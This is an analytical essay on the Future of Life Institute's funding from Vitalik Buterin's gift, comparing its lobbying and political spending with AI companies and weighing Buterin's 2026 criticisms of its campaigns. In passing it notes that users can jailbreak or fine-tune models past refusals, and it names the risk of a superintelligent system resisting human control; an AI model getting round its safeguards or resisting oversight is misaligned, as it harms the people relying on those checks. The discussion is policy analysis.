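Emma Saunders-Hastings, another political theorist, argues in *Private Virtues, Public Vices* (2022) that a gift can do a great deal of good and still damage equality, by giving the donor undue influence over public matters or by letting the donor decide what is good for other people. For example, a town that depends on a billionaire to fund its schools may lose some control over them, even if the schools are excellent.

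In her account, donors' control is a large part of the problem, and on this point FLI looks better than most recipients of huge gifts. But when Buterin gave up control of the money, the influence passed to FLI's five directors, whom the public did not choose either.

Rules about money in politics have to work before anyone knows who is right, so they can't exempt only the people who turn out to be correct. Someone who believes AI could kill everyone may argue that objections to the amount of money matter little by comparison, and that it would be foolish to give up an advantage for the sake of fairness. But people on every side of politics think their own cause is urgent enough to justify an exception.

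### Replies from pluralism and free association

Pluralists see democracy as a competition among many organized groups. They don't think the groups need equal resources, as long as no single group wins everywhere. On this view, FLI's money looks useful, because without it legislators would hear mostly from companies with products to sell.

Private money can also support views that most people ignore. Governments tend to fund what most voters want, which makes it hard for people worried about something unfamiliar to get public funding. A few rich donors with unusual views may be the only ones willing to fund early warnings, some of which are correct.

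This reply does not fully answer the objection, because two billionaires who spend equal amounts on opposite sides still far outspend everyone else. They also choose the subject of debate. Legislators may spend a year on whether to ban superintelligence or speed up its development, while a question with no rich patron, such as how employers use AI to watch their workers, gets a single hearing.

The second reply is based on freedom of association. People are entitled to pool their money and speak together, as members of unions and churches do, and a government that could decide which groups are too loud could easily abuse that power. American constitutional law largely supports this view. In *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), the Supreme Court rejected the idea that government may restrict some people's speech to make other people's relatively louder.

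The free association argument works better for some of FLI's allies than for FLI. The organizations that signed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) include the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, which belongs to the largest American union federation, and SAG-AFTRA, the screen actors' union. Union members pay dues, elect their leaders and can vote them out. FLI has no comparable membership, and almost all its money came from one person. The signatories also include the Institute for Family Studies, an FLI grantee, so the list is not purely an example of free association.

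Still, when a union with its own members and money joins a campaign, that is better evidence of public support than anything FLI could pay for.

Someone can accept both replies and still want limits. Many democracies cap election spending without banning political groups, and the US tax code already treats lobbying by charities differently from their other speech. The size objection is most convincing as an argument for rules that apply to everyone with a lot of money, because silencing FLI alone would make political influence less equal.

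### Comparing FLI with its opponents

Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the nonprofit Alliance for Secure AI Action, said in October 2026 that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation." Sacks had said almost the opposite a year earlier. Both were exaggerating, though each could find numbers to support his claim. FLI's $665.8 million gift, for example, is 25 times what Meta spent on federal lobbying in 2025, but that compares a one-time gift at paper value with a year's spending on a single activity.

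A fairer comparison sets yearly lobbying against yearly lobbying. *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*, citing Bloomberg, has the companies' totals for 2025. FLI's figure in this table is the estimate of about $360,000 in fees to Dentons:

| Organization | US federal lobbying in 2025 | Multiple of FLI's estimated fees |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | $26.29 million | 73 |
| Amazon | $17.89 million | 50 |
| Alphabet | $13.10 million | 36 |
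| Microsoft | $9.36 million | 26 |
| Nvidia | $4.9 million | 14 |
| FLI | About $0.36 million | 1 |

These ratios overstate the gap somewhat. The companies' totals cover lobbying on taxes, privacy and many other issues besides AI, and they include the cost of in-house staff, while FLI's figure covers only an outside firm. But even if FLI had spent $1 million, the most the expenditure test allows without a tax, Meta would have spent 26 times as much and Nvidia about five times as much.

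The companies that make the leading AI models started later and are catching up. Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026) reported that Anthropic spent $1.6 million and OpenAI $1 million in the first three months of 2026, a record for both. Stan's *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (2026) reported that Anthropic spent $1.97 million, OpenAI $1.2 million and Nvidia $1.25 million in the next quarter. Anthropic spent more than five times as much in those three months as FLI seems to have paid Dentons in a year.

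*Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO), puts the three companies' combined spending at about $7.5 million in the third quarter, 23 percent more than in the second. Stan's figures also show a clear rise, but they add up to only $4.4 million for the second quarter, while POGO's imply about $6.1 million. POGO may have counted some money twice by adding the fees that outside lobbying firms reported to the companies' own totals, which normally include those fees already.

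Older technology companies still spend much more. Issue One, which campaigns for political reform, counted $20 million in federal lobbying by 11 technology companies in the first quarter of 2026, including $7.1 million by Meta (*Reeling From Major Lawsuit Losses, Big Tech Injects Huge Sums*, 2026). Fortune (2026) noted that large technology companies' lobbying had nearly doubled since 2020. Gold (2026) reported in *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* that Meta spent another $5.9 million in the third quarter.

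The imbalance is similar in Brussels. LobbyControl's *The EU’s 2026 Corporate Lobby League* (2026) found that the 23 technology companies and associations with the largest lobbying budgets declared a combined €73 million a year, up 58 percent since 2020. That is about 163 times the €446,619 that FLI reported for its EU advocacy. On average, each spent about seven times as much as FLI. Meta spent more than €10 million, at least 22 times FLI's total.

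Organizations report these sums themselves, and LobbyControl, a German group that campaigns for stricter lobbying rules, doubts many of them. It excluded 16 companies and associations whose declared spending looked implausibly high, and it suspects that some of the largest corporate lobbies declare too little. Meeting records are a useful second measure because officials publish them. In 2025, 40 percent of meetings with commissioners' advisers were with companies and 29 percent were with business associations. Nonprofits accounted for 16 percent, down from 22 percent under the previous Commission.

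The comparison is least equal in election spending, because a charity like FLI may not spend on elections at all. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, calculates that cryptocurrency and AI super PACs spent $250 million on the 2026 US midterm elections. A super PAC is a political fund that can raise and spend unlimited amounts as long as it doesn't coordinate with candidates. About $170 million of the total was cryptocurrency money, leaving about $80 million for AI. FLI's nearest equivalent is its Protect What's Human campaign, which can spend up to $8 million on advertisements that don't mention candidates.

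Larger figures in circulation count contributions to political funds, not election spending. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) says that AI companies, executives and investors gave more than $180 million to political groups before the midterms, and White has tracked more than $400 million in contributions from cryptocurrency and AI companies. Some of those funds had not spent the money, so counting the contributions as election spending would repeat the mistake of treating Buterin's whole gift as FLI's lobbying budget.

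AI companies also disagree about regulation. Of the two largest AI super PAC networks, Leading the Future opposes strict regulation and Public First backs candidates who want more safeguards. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) reports that the two networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries, including $21.3 million for or against one candidate, Alex Bores, who had written an AI bill in New York. So Steinhauser was wrong that all the money is on one side, and some of the money for regulation comes from people who build AI.

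Campaign Legal Center, which wants stricter rules on political money, comes closest to objecting consistently to the amount of money. It argues that spending "far beyond the reach of nearly all Americans" drowns out ordinary voters, and it criticizes Anthropic too, even though Anthropic is friendlier to regulation than many of its rivals. But it also stresses that these donors expect to profit, and the changes it proposes to election law would barely affect FLI.

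FLI also compares fairly well on secrecy. It made its money hard to follow, but it named its main donor. Bot Mutiny, summarizing an analysis by The Intercept, reports that Leading the Future routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, and that a watchdog says this broke disclosure rules.

FLI is very large for a charity, however. It spent $46.2 million in 2025, more than twenty times The Future Society's 2023 budget of about €2 million. A small nonprofit that works on a different AI problem has to compete with FLI for legislators' time, and may have to ask FLI for a grant. If the objection to FLI's size is about which concerns public-interest groups raise with government, FLI's wealth matters a great deal regardless of how much Meta spends.

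### Does money buy access?

The first premise of the argument has good experimental support, at least for campaign donations. Joshua Kalla and David Broockman (2016), in *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*, worked with a political organization that asked 191 congressional offices to meet some of its members, all of whom had donated to campaigns. The researchers randomly assigned each office a request that described the members as donors or one that called them only local constituents.

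Senior officials were three to four times as likely to make themselves available when the meeting request mentioned donations. The member of Congress or chief of staff agreed to attend in 12.5 percent of those cases, compared with 2.4 percent when the request didn't mention donations. Because offices were randomly assigned one of the two requests, the difference can't be due to donors being better informed or more persistent.

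FLI can't use campaign donations to gain access to legislators, but its opponents can, through their executives and political funds. The experiment by Kalla and Broockman therefore suggests that a charity with half a billion dollars is at a disadvantage against companies that can spend a small part of that amount on elections. It doesn't show that access changed any legislator's vote, because they measured only who came to the meetings.

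### Does access change the law?

Evidence for the second premise is much weaker. For *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), Frank Baumgartner and colleagues followed 98 randomly selected issues in Washington from 1999 to 2002 and interviewed more than 300 lobbyists and officials. About 60 percent of the campaigns for change achieved none. Differences in resources explained less than 5 percent of the difference between success and failure.

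Money may still matter. Most issues had rich organizations on both sides, so their efforts may have cancelled out. The study also took existing law as its starting point, and rich groups may have got much of what they wanted into that law years earlier. It could not include ideas that never reached Congress for lack of money to promote them.

The study does show that stopping a law is much easier than passing one. A bill needs support from committees, both houses and the president, and opponents can block it at any of these stages. FLI's main proposals would all change the law, so an AI company that dislikes them needs only for Congress to do nothing. Even if FLI matched its opponents' spending, it could still expect to lose most of the time.

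Companies sometimes get very high returns from lobbying. In *Measuring Rates of Return for Lobbying Expenditures*, Raquel Alexander, Stephen Mazza and Susan Scholz (2009) calculated that companies saved more than $220 in tax for every dollar they spent lobbying for a temporary US tax break on foreign profits, which Congress passed in 2004. The return on each extra dollar was surely lower, because the tax break was probably worth most to the companies that lobbied hardest, and Congress might have passed it with less lobbying. The tax break was a technical measure that had a few large winners and drew little public attention. AI companies may have similar opportunities when officials write exemptions, testing standards and reporting rules, but a ban on superintelligence is too conspicuous to pass that way.

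*Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* suggests that large spenders had been "rewarded" by friendlier federal policy, including the reversal of a ban on selling advanced chips to China. Nvidia had increased its lobbying budget sevenfold in 2025. The order of events is suggestive, as it was when France adopted much of FLI's position on the AI Act. But Nvidia's increase could be a result of the chip dispute as well as a cause of its outcome, and the White House had its own reasons for supporting the industry. Timing alone is no better evidence of Nvidia's influence than it is of FLI's influence on the French text.

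Research on the EU is more encouraging for small advocates. Heike Klüver (2013), in *Lobbying in the European Union*, used computerized text analysis to compare the positions of 2,696 interest groups with 56 European Commission proposals. She found that a group's success depended on the whole coalition on its side of an issue. Coalitions did better when they supplied more information and had more public support and economic power. A group's own budget is therefore a poor guide to its chances if its allies are strong.

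That fits FLI's experience with the AI Act, where it had many allies on its main request and less success with its more distinctive ones. Buterin's money could pay for expertise but couldn't create the coalition that supported the main request.

Business does not always win in Brussels either. *Interest Group Success in the European Union* (Andreas Dür, Patrick Bernhagen and David Marshall, 2015) examined 70 legislative proposals from 2008 to 2010 and found that business groups were less successful than citizens' groups. The main reason was that the Commission and Parliament often wanted new regulation, while companies wanted to keep the existing rules.

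FLI had that advantage in 2021, when the Commission had just proposed a new law on AI, but no longer has it. The Commission's Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to existing laws, would loosen parts of the AI Act. LobbyControl reports that 114 of the 138 attendees at the Commission's workshops on the package were companies and only nine were civil society organizations. FLI and its allies are now defending a law, so they can still benefit from how hard laws are to change, but the officials who write the first draft have moved away from their position.

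### What money can do outside the legislature

The 2026 midterms show why win rate is a poor measure of political money's influence. Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's main super PAC, advertised that its candidates had won 86 of 93 races. White found that its candidates won all 74 races in which they were clear or likely favorites, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. About half of the $154.5 million Fairshake spent supported candidates who lost. In Ohio, the industry spent $64 million to keep Sherrod Brown out of the Senate, but he won.

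Money can still influence politicians even if it is never spent against them. White argues that much of these funds' power comes from legislators' fear of them, so a member of Congress may drop a bill even if no one has spent money to oppose it. That influence wouldn't appear in records of lobbying or election spending. FLI can't make this kind of threat, though its advertisements could frighten a legislator who thinks voters agree with the ads.

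AI money also produced a backlash. Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that the AI super PACs changed tactics after opposition from both parties. By late October only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general elections, according to Bot Mutiny, and Leading the Future's network still had $34 million in cash. Bores lost his primary, but he said the spending for and against him had "really served to elevate the issue of AI." FLI could face a similar backlash if voters see its advertisements as another rich group's attempt to tell them what to think.

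The biggest recent shift in public attention cost almost nothing. Coxon's resignation posts had 173 million views within a few weeks, and Johnston cites polling from Blue Rose Research in which AI's importance to the public rose more in one week than in the previous year. Years of donor-funded reports, newsletters and fellowships may have made journalists and legislators readier to take the warning seriously, which is the kind of slow influence Weiss-Blatt has in mind. But the posts apparently did more in a week than the television advertisements FLI had been paying for since February.

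## The donor's own criticism in 2026

On March 13, 2026, Vitalik Buterin publicly criticized the kind of political campaigning that his gift was paying for. He had told FLI about his disagreements several times before, but had no power to make it change course. This is good evidence that he doesn't control FLI, but it also shows how little outsiders can do if its directors use the money badly.

### The March statement

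Buterin was answering people who held him responsible for FLI's policies. EtherWorld's *Vitalik Addresses Online Claims About His FLI Donation* quotes the start of his X post, in which he complained of posts "connecting me to various policy actions that they take." According to EtherWorld, he said the gift gave him no part in running FLI and did not mean he endorsed all its positions.

Buterin said he gave the tokens because FLI had shown him a "comprehensive roadmap" for reducing all the major existential risks, including biological, nuclear and AI risks. Bitcoinist's *Vitalik Buterin’s SHIB Gift Backfires?* quotes this part of the post at length. The roadmap also included work for peace and what he called "pro-epistemics" work, which means helping people find out what is true when others are trying to mislead them.

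FLI then raised far more from the tokens than Buterin had expected, and moved toward cultural and political action. CryptoPotato's *Vitalik Buterin Distances Himself From FLI’s Push on AI Safety* reports that, according to Buterin, FLI made this shift because it thought progress toward artificial general intelligence had changed the situation since 2021, and that it had to counter the large sums AI companies were spending on lobbying.

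FLI's record supports part of this account. Its spending on marketing and communications rose sixfold between 2023 and 2025. But FLI also continued its older program. It was still funding research on nuclear war in 2024 and had paid for the Improve the News Foundation's truth-finding work. It had probably hired lobbyists in Washington before the gift, so politics wasn't new to it either. The bigger change was that FLI began spending millions of dollars to mobilize the public.

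Buterin also praised some of FLI's recent work. *Vitalik Buterin Distances Himself From FLI’s AI Strategy* (2026), which the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC republished, reports that he liked the Pro-Human AI Declaration because it united conservatives, progressives, libertarians and religious leaders. He welcomed FLI's research on how to stop AI from concentrating power, wished FLI well and urged it to be careful. The declaration is itself cultural and political action, so he can't object to all such work. He seems to object to campaigns that could end with a few people controlling AI.

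### Why he expects political campaigns to backfire

Buterin mainly worries that large political campaigns "with big money pools" could cause a backlash and produce solutions that are "both authoritarian and fragile," even if nobody intended that. A solution is fragile if people can easily get around it, and authoritarian if it gives a few people power over everyone else. He thinks fragility tends to lead to authoritarianism.

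His example is protection against engineered diseases. He says FLI's main approach has been to build safeguards into AI models and biosynthesis devices (machines that make biological material such as DNA) so that they refuse dangerous requests. But users can "jailbreak" a model by wording a request to get past its safeguards, or fine-tune it (train it further) until it stops refusing. A company that runs a model on its own computers can watch for these tricks and respond, but the developer of an open model can't.

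Anyone who relies on refusals therefore has a reason to ban open models. Buterin fears the next step would be helping one "good-guy AI company" dominate the world and stop everyone else from reaching the same level. People in other countries would have good reason to resist, and he warns that such approaches "make the rest of the world your enemy."

The first step is realistic, because FLI had already proposed limits on open-source models, and critics attacked those proposals in 2024. The second step doesn't describe FLI well, because its proposed ban on superintelligence would apply to every company, including the most trusted one. Buterin could reply that FLI can't control what legislators do once it has alarmed them. They might adopt the limits on open models but ignore the ban, which would cost large companies much more than the limits would. This concern is reasonable, since FLI got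 only part of what it asked for in Brussels.

Buterin also argues that rules on dangerous technology tend to exempt national security organizations, which may be among the most dangerous users. The EU's AI Act, for example, does not cover AI used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes. FLI is campaigning for a treaty on autonomous weapons, which would cover some of these exempt uses.

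He made a similar argument in January 2025, when he wrote that government-funded research might have caused the Covid pandemic. Covid's origin is still disputed, which makes it a weak example, but his point about exemptions doesn't depend on it. Bitcoinist reports that he also supported making people who use AI legally liable for the harm it causes. Liability would leave users free to use open models, but it works poorly for the worst disasters, because nobody who started a pandemic could afford to compensate the victims.

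### The defenses he would rather fund

Buterin calls his alternative d/acc, short for defensive acceleration. It means developing technology that protects people from attack and publishing the designs so that anyone can use them. He argues that islands and mountainous countries tend to be freer because they are easier to defend, while open steppe is easier to conquer. Better defensive technology could, on this view, make the whole world easier to defend and therefore freer.

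His examples are air filtration, early detection of pandemics and secure hardware (computer equipment that is hard to hack or tamper with). A filter can remove a virus from the air whether the virus came from a terrorist with an AI model or from a government laboratory, and it works without anyone deciding who may use AI.

Buterin said he had recently committed about $40 million to this work, much of it for secure hardware. That is nearly as much as FLI spent in 2025. As MEXC notes, secure hardware would also benefit Ethereum's users. Since Buterin's fortune is in ether, he has a clearer financial interest in the technology he prefers than he had in FLI's campaign for AI rules.

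Safeguards and defenses can work together. Suppose safeguards in AI models and biosynthesis devices stop 80 percent of attempted attacks, and filters and early detection prevent 75 percent of the harm from the rest. Together they leave 5 percent of the harm, while the safeguards alone would leave 20 percent and the filters and detection alone would leave 25 percent. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how an imperfect safeguard can still be worth having. Buterin's objection is strongest against relying on safeguards alone.

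His defenses do much less about the danger that most worries FLI, a superintelligent system that resists human control. Secure hardware might make it harder for such a system to break into other computers, but air filters would help only if it used a disease as a weapon.

Much of the disagreement therefore depends on how soon superintelligence might arrive. If it comes as soon as Aguirre has suggested, there is too little time to refit the world's buildings and replace its computers, and stopping the companies looks more urgent. If superintelligence is decades away, better defenses have time to spread, and badly designed restrictions could do lasting damage for little benefit.

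### The November essay

On November 28, Buterin (2026) returned to these fears in *Contra Scott on SURA*, a reply to the blogger Scott Alexander, whom he has considered one of his heroes since he was a teenager. SURA, short for "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness," is the idea that employees who think their AI company is recklessly building something that could end the world should resign and explain their concerns to the media and governments.

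Alexander opposed SURA and wanted to preserve an alternative called Plan C. In Buterin's summary, AI companies that care about safety would race as far ahead of the others as they could. When their AI was about to become dangerously powerful, they would agree among themselves to pause and concentrate on making one system safe. They would release that system just before less careful companies caught up.

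This plan is close to the "good-guy AI company" that Buterin warned about in March, though it came from Alexander and not from FLI. Buterin thinks the plan amounts to much the same as openly trying to dominate the world, however good its supporters' intentions. EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026) reports that he doubts several of the plan's assumptions, including that anyone can make such a system safe and that the leading company could keep control during a race. If several companies followed the plan, each could come to see the others as a threat.

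He has criticized Anthropic on similar grounds. In an article on Anthropic's complaint that competing open models lack safety guardrails, MEXC reports that he saw a world where the strongest make the rules. He feared that AI safety could become indistinguishable from the belief that "our company/our country deserves to run the world."

The essay also includes a principle that applies to FLI's advertising. Alexander once distinguished methods that favor whoever is right, such as logical debate, from methods that work equally well for anyone, such as violence and emotional rhetoric. Debate favors the side with the truth because, in good conditions, that side can offer better evidence. Buterin still holds to this distinction and accuses Alexander of abandoning it.

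By that standard, FLI's research is easier to defend than its television advertisements. Leading the Future can buy the same airtime to argue against AI rules. FLI could answer that its opponents will advertise whether or not it does, so if it stopped, viewers would hear only one side. That is a reasonable defense, but FLI would still be competing on spending with a group that has more money.

Buterin's alternatives would also need political support. He has suggested dividing a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, among several countries so that no single organization holds them all. EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company* (2026) reports that he also wants public access to models, cryptographic checks and international oversight. Someone would have to persuade governments to agree to that oversight, which is the kind of work FLI's policy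 staff do.

Alexander's reply gives FLI's supporters another argument. *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes him as saying that his first choice is a pause that everyone accepts, including governments. His second is a pause among the companies that care most about safety, which he admits they might fail to arrange. His first choice is close to what FLI wants. If FLI's campaign fails, more people who fear AI may support whichever company they trust most, which is the outcome Buterin is trying to prevent.

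### Would he have objected to $25 million?

Buterin's criticism is stronger evidence that he lacks control over FLI in 2026 than that he had no influence in 2021. When he made the gift, he agreed with FLI's plans, so he had no reason to push for different ones. In 2026, he also had a reason to distance himself from FLI, because people were blaming him for its policies. He could have done that just by saying he had no vote, but he argued against a central part of FLI's strategy, and FLI continued the advertising campaign it had launched in February.

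Buterin would probably have had much less to criticize if FLI had received only $25 million for the tokens. The research grants program that FLI announced in July 2021 would have used up the whole gift. At FLI's 2025 rate of spending, $25 million would last about six and a half months. FLI could hardly have promised up to $8 million for advertisements in 2026 without another donor.

He argues that safeguards in AI models are easy to get around and that a ban on open models would concentrate power. Those objections would apply whatever FLI's budget was, but his fear of "big money pools" depends on FLI having a lot of money.

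The amount alone doesn't seem to bother him, since he is putting tens of millions of dollars into secure hardware. Nothing in his argument suggests he would mind FLI spending all $500 million on air filters. He objects to very large sums in politics, especially when they support policies that he thinks would concentrate power. A $500 million political campaign for d/acc would be a harder test of his consistency. He ought to worry about that too, even though he likes the cause, because it could also provoke a backlash.

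### Who can hold FLI to account?

Buterin's low estimate may help explain why he attached no conditions. An unconditional gift of $25 million to a trusted charity is not especially risky. A donor who expected the gift to bring in $500 million might have paid in installments or restricted the money to the purposes in FLI's roadmap. Since Buterin did neither, FLI's directors were free to change their plans.

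They had good reasons to want that freedom. FLI drew up its roadmap before ChatGPT existed, and a charity that can't respond to such a large change may waste its money. But the same freedom lets directors change plans for the worse, and the donor can then only try to persuade them.

If Buterin had kept a veto, he could have stopped the advertisements in 2026, but every major FLI policy since 2021 would have needed at least his tacit approval. This would have given critics who worry about donors controlling charities a much stronger case. A restriction written into the original gift, such as a cap on the share that FLI could spend on political campaigns, would have limited the directors without giving Buterin a say in later decisions.

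Legal remedies are limited. State attorneys general can act against directors who misuse a charity's money, and the IRS can penalize a charity for excessive lobbying or improper payments to insiders. Neither is likely to intervene over FLI's preference for advertisements over air filters, since a charity may lawfully choose either. Lightcone could stop paying FLI, but at last report all four of Lightcone's directors were also directors of FLI.

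FLI's allies have more influence over FLI than its donor does. FLI depends on unions, churches and well-known signatories to show that concern about AI is widespread, and they can leave if they dislike its methods. Public criticism from Buterin can also hurt FLI's reputation, though any effect on its spending is hard to see so far.

Donors will regain some power over FLI when Lightcone's money runs low, because FLI will then need supporters who can ask for changes before they give. FLI's board could provide a check sooner by adding several directors who have no role at Lightcone or the other related charities.
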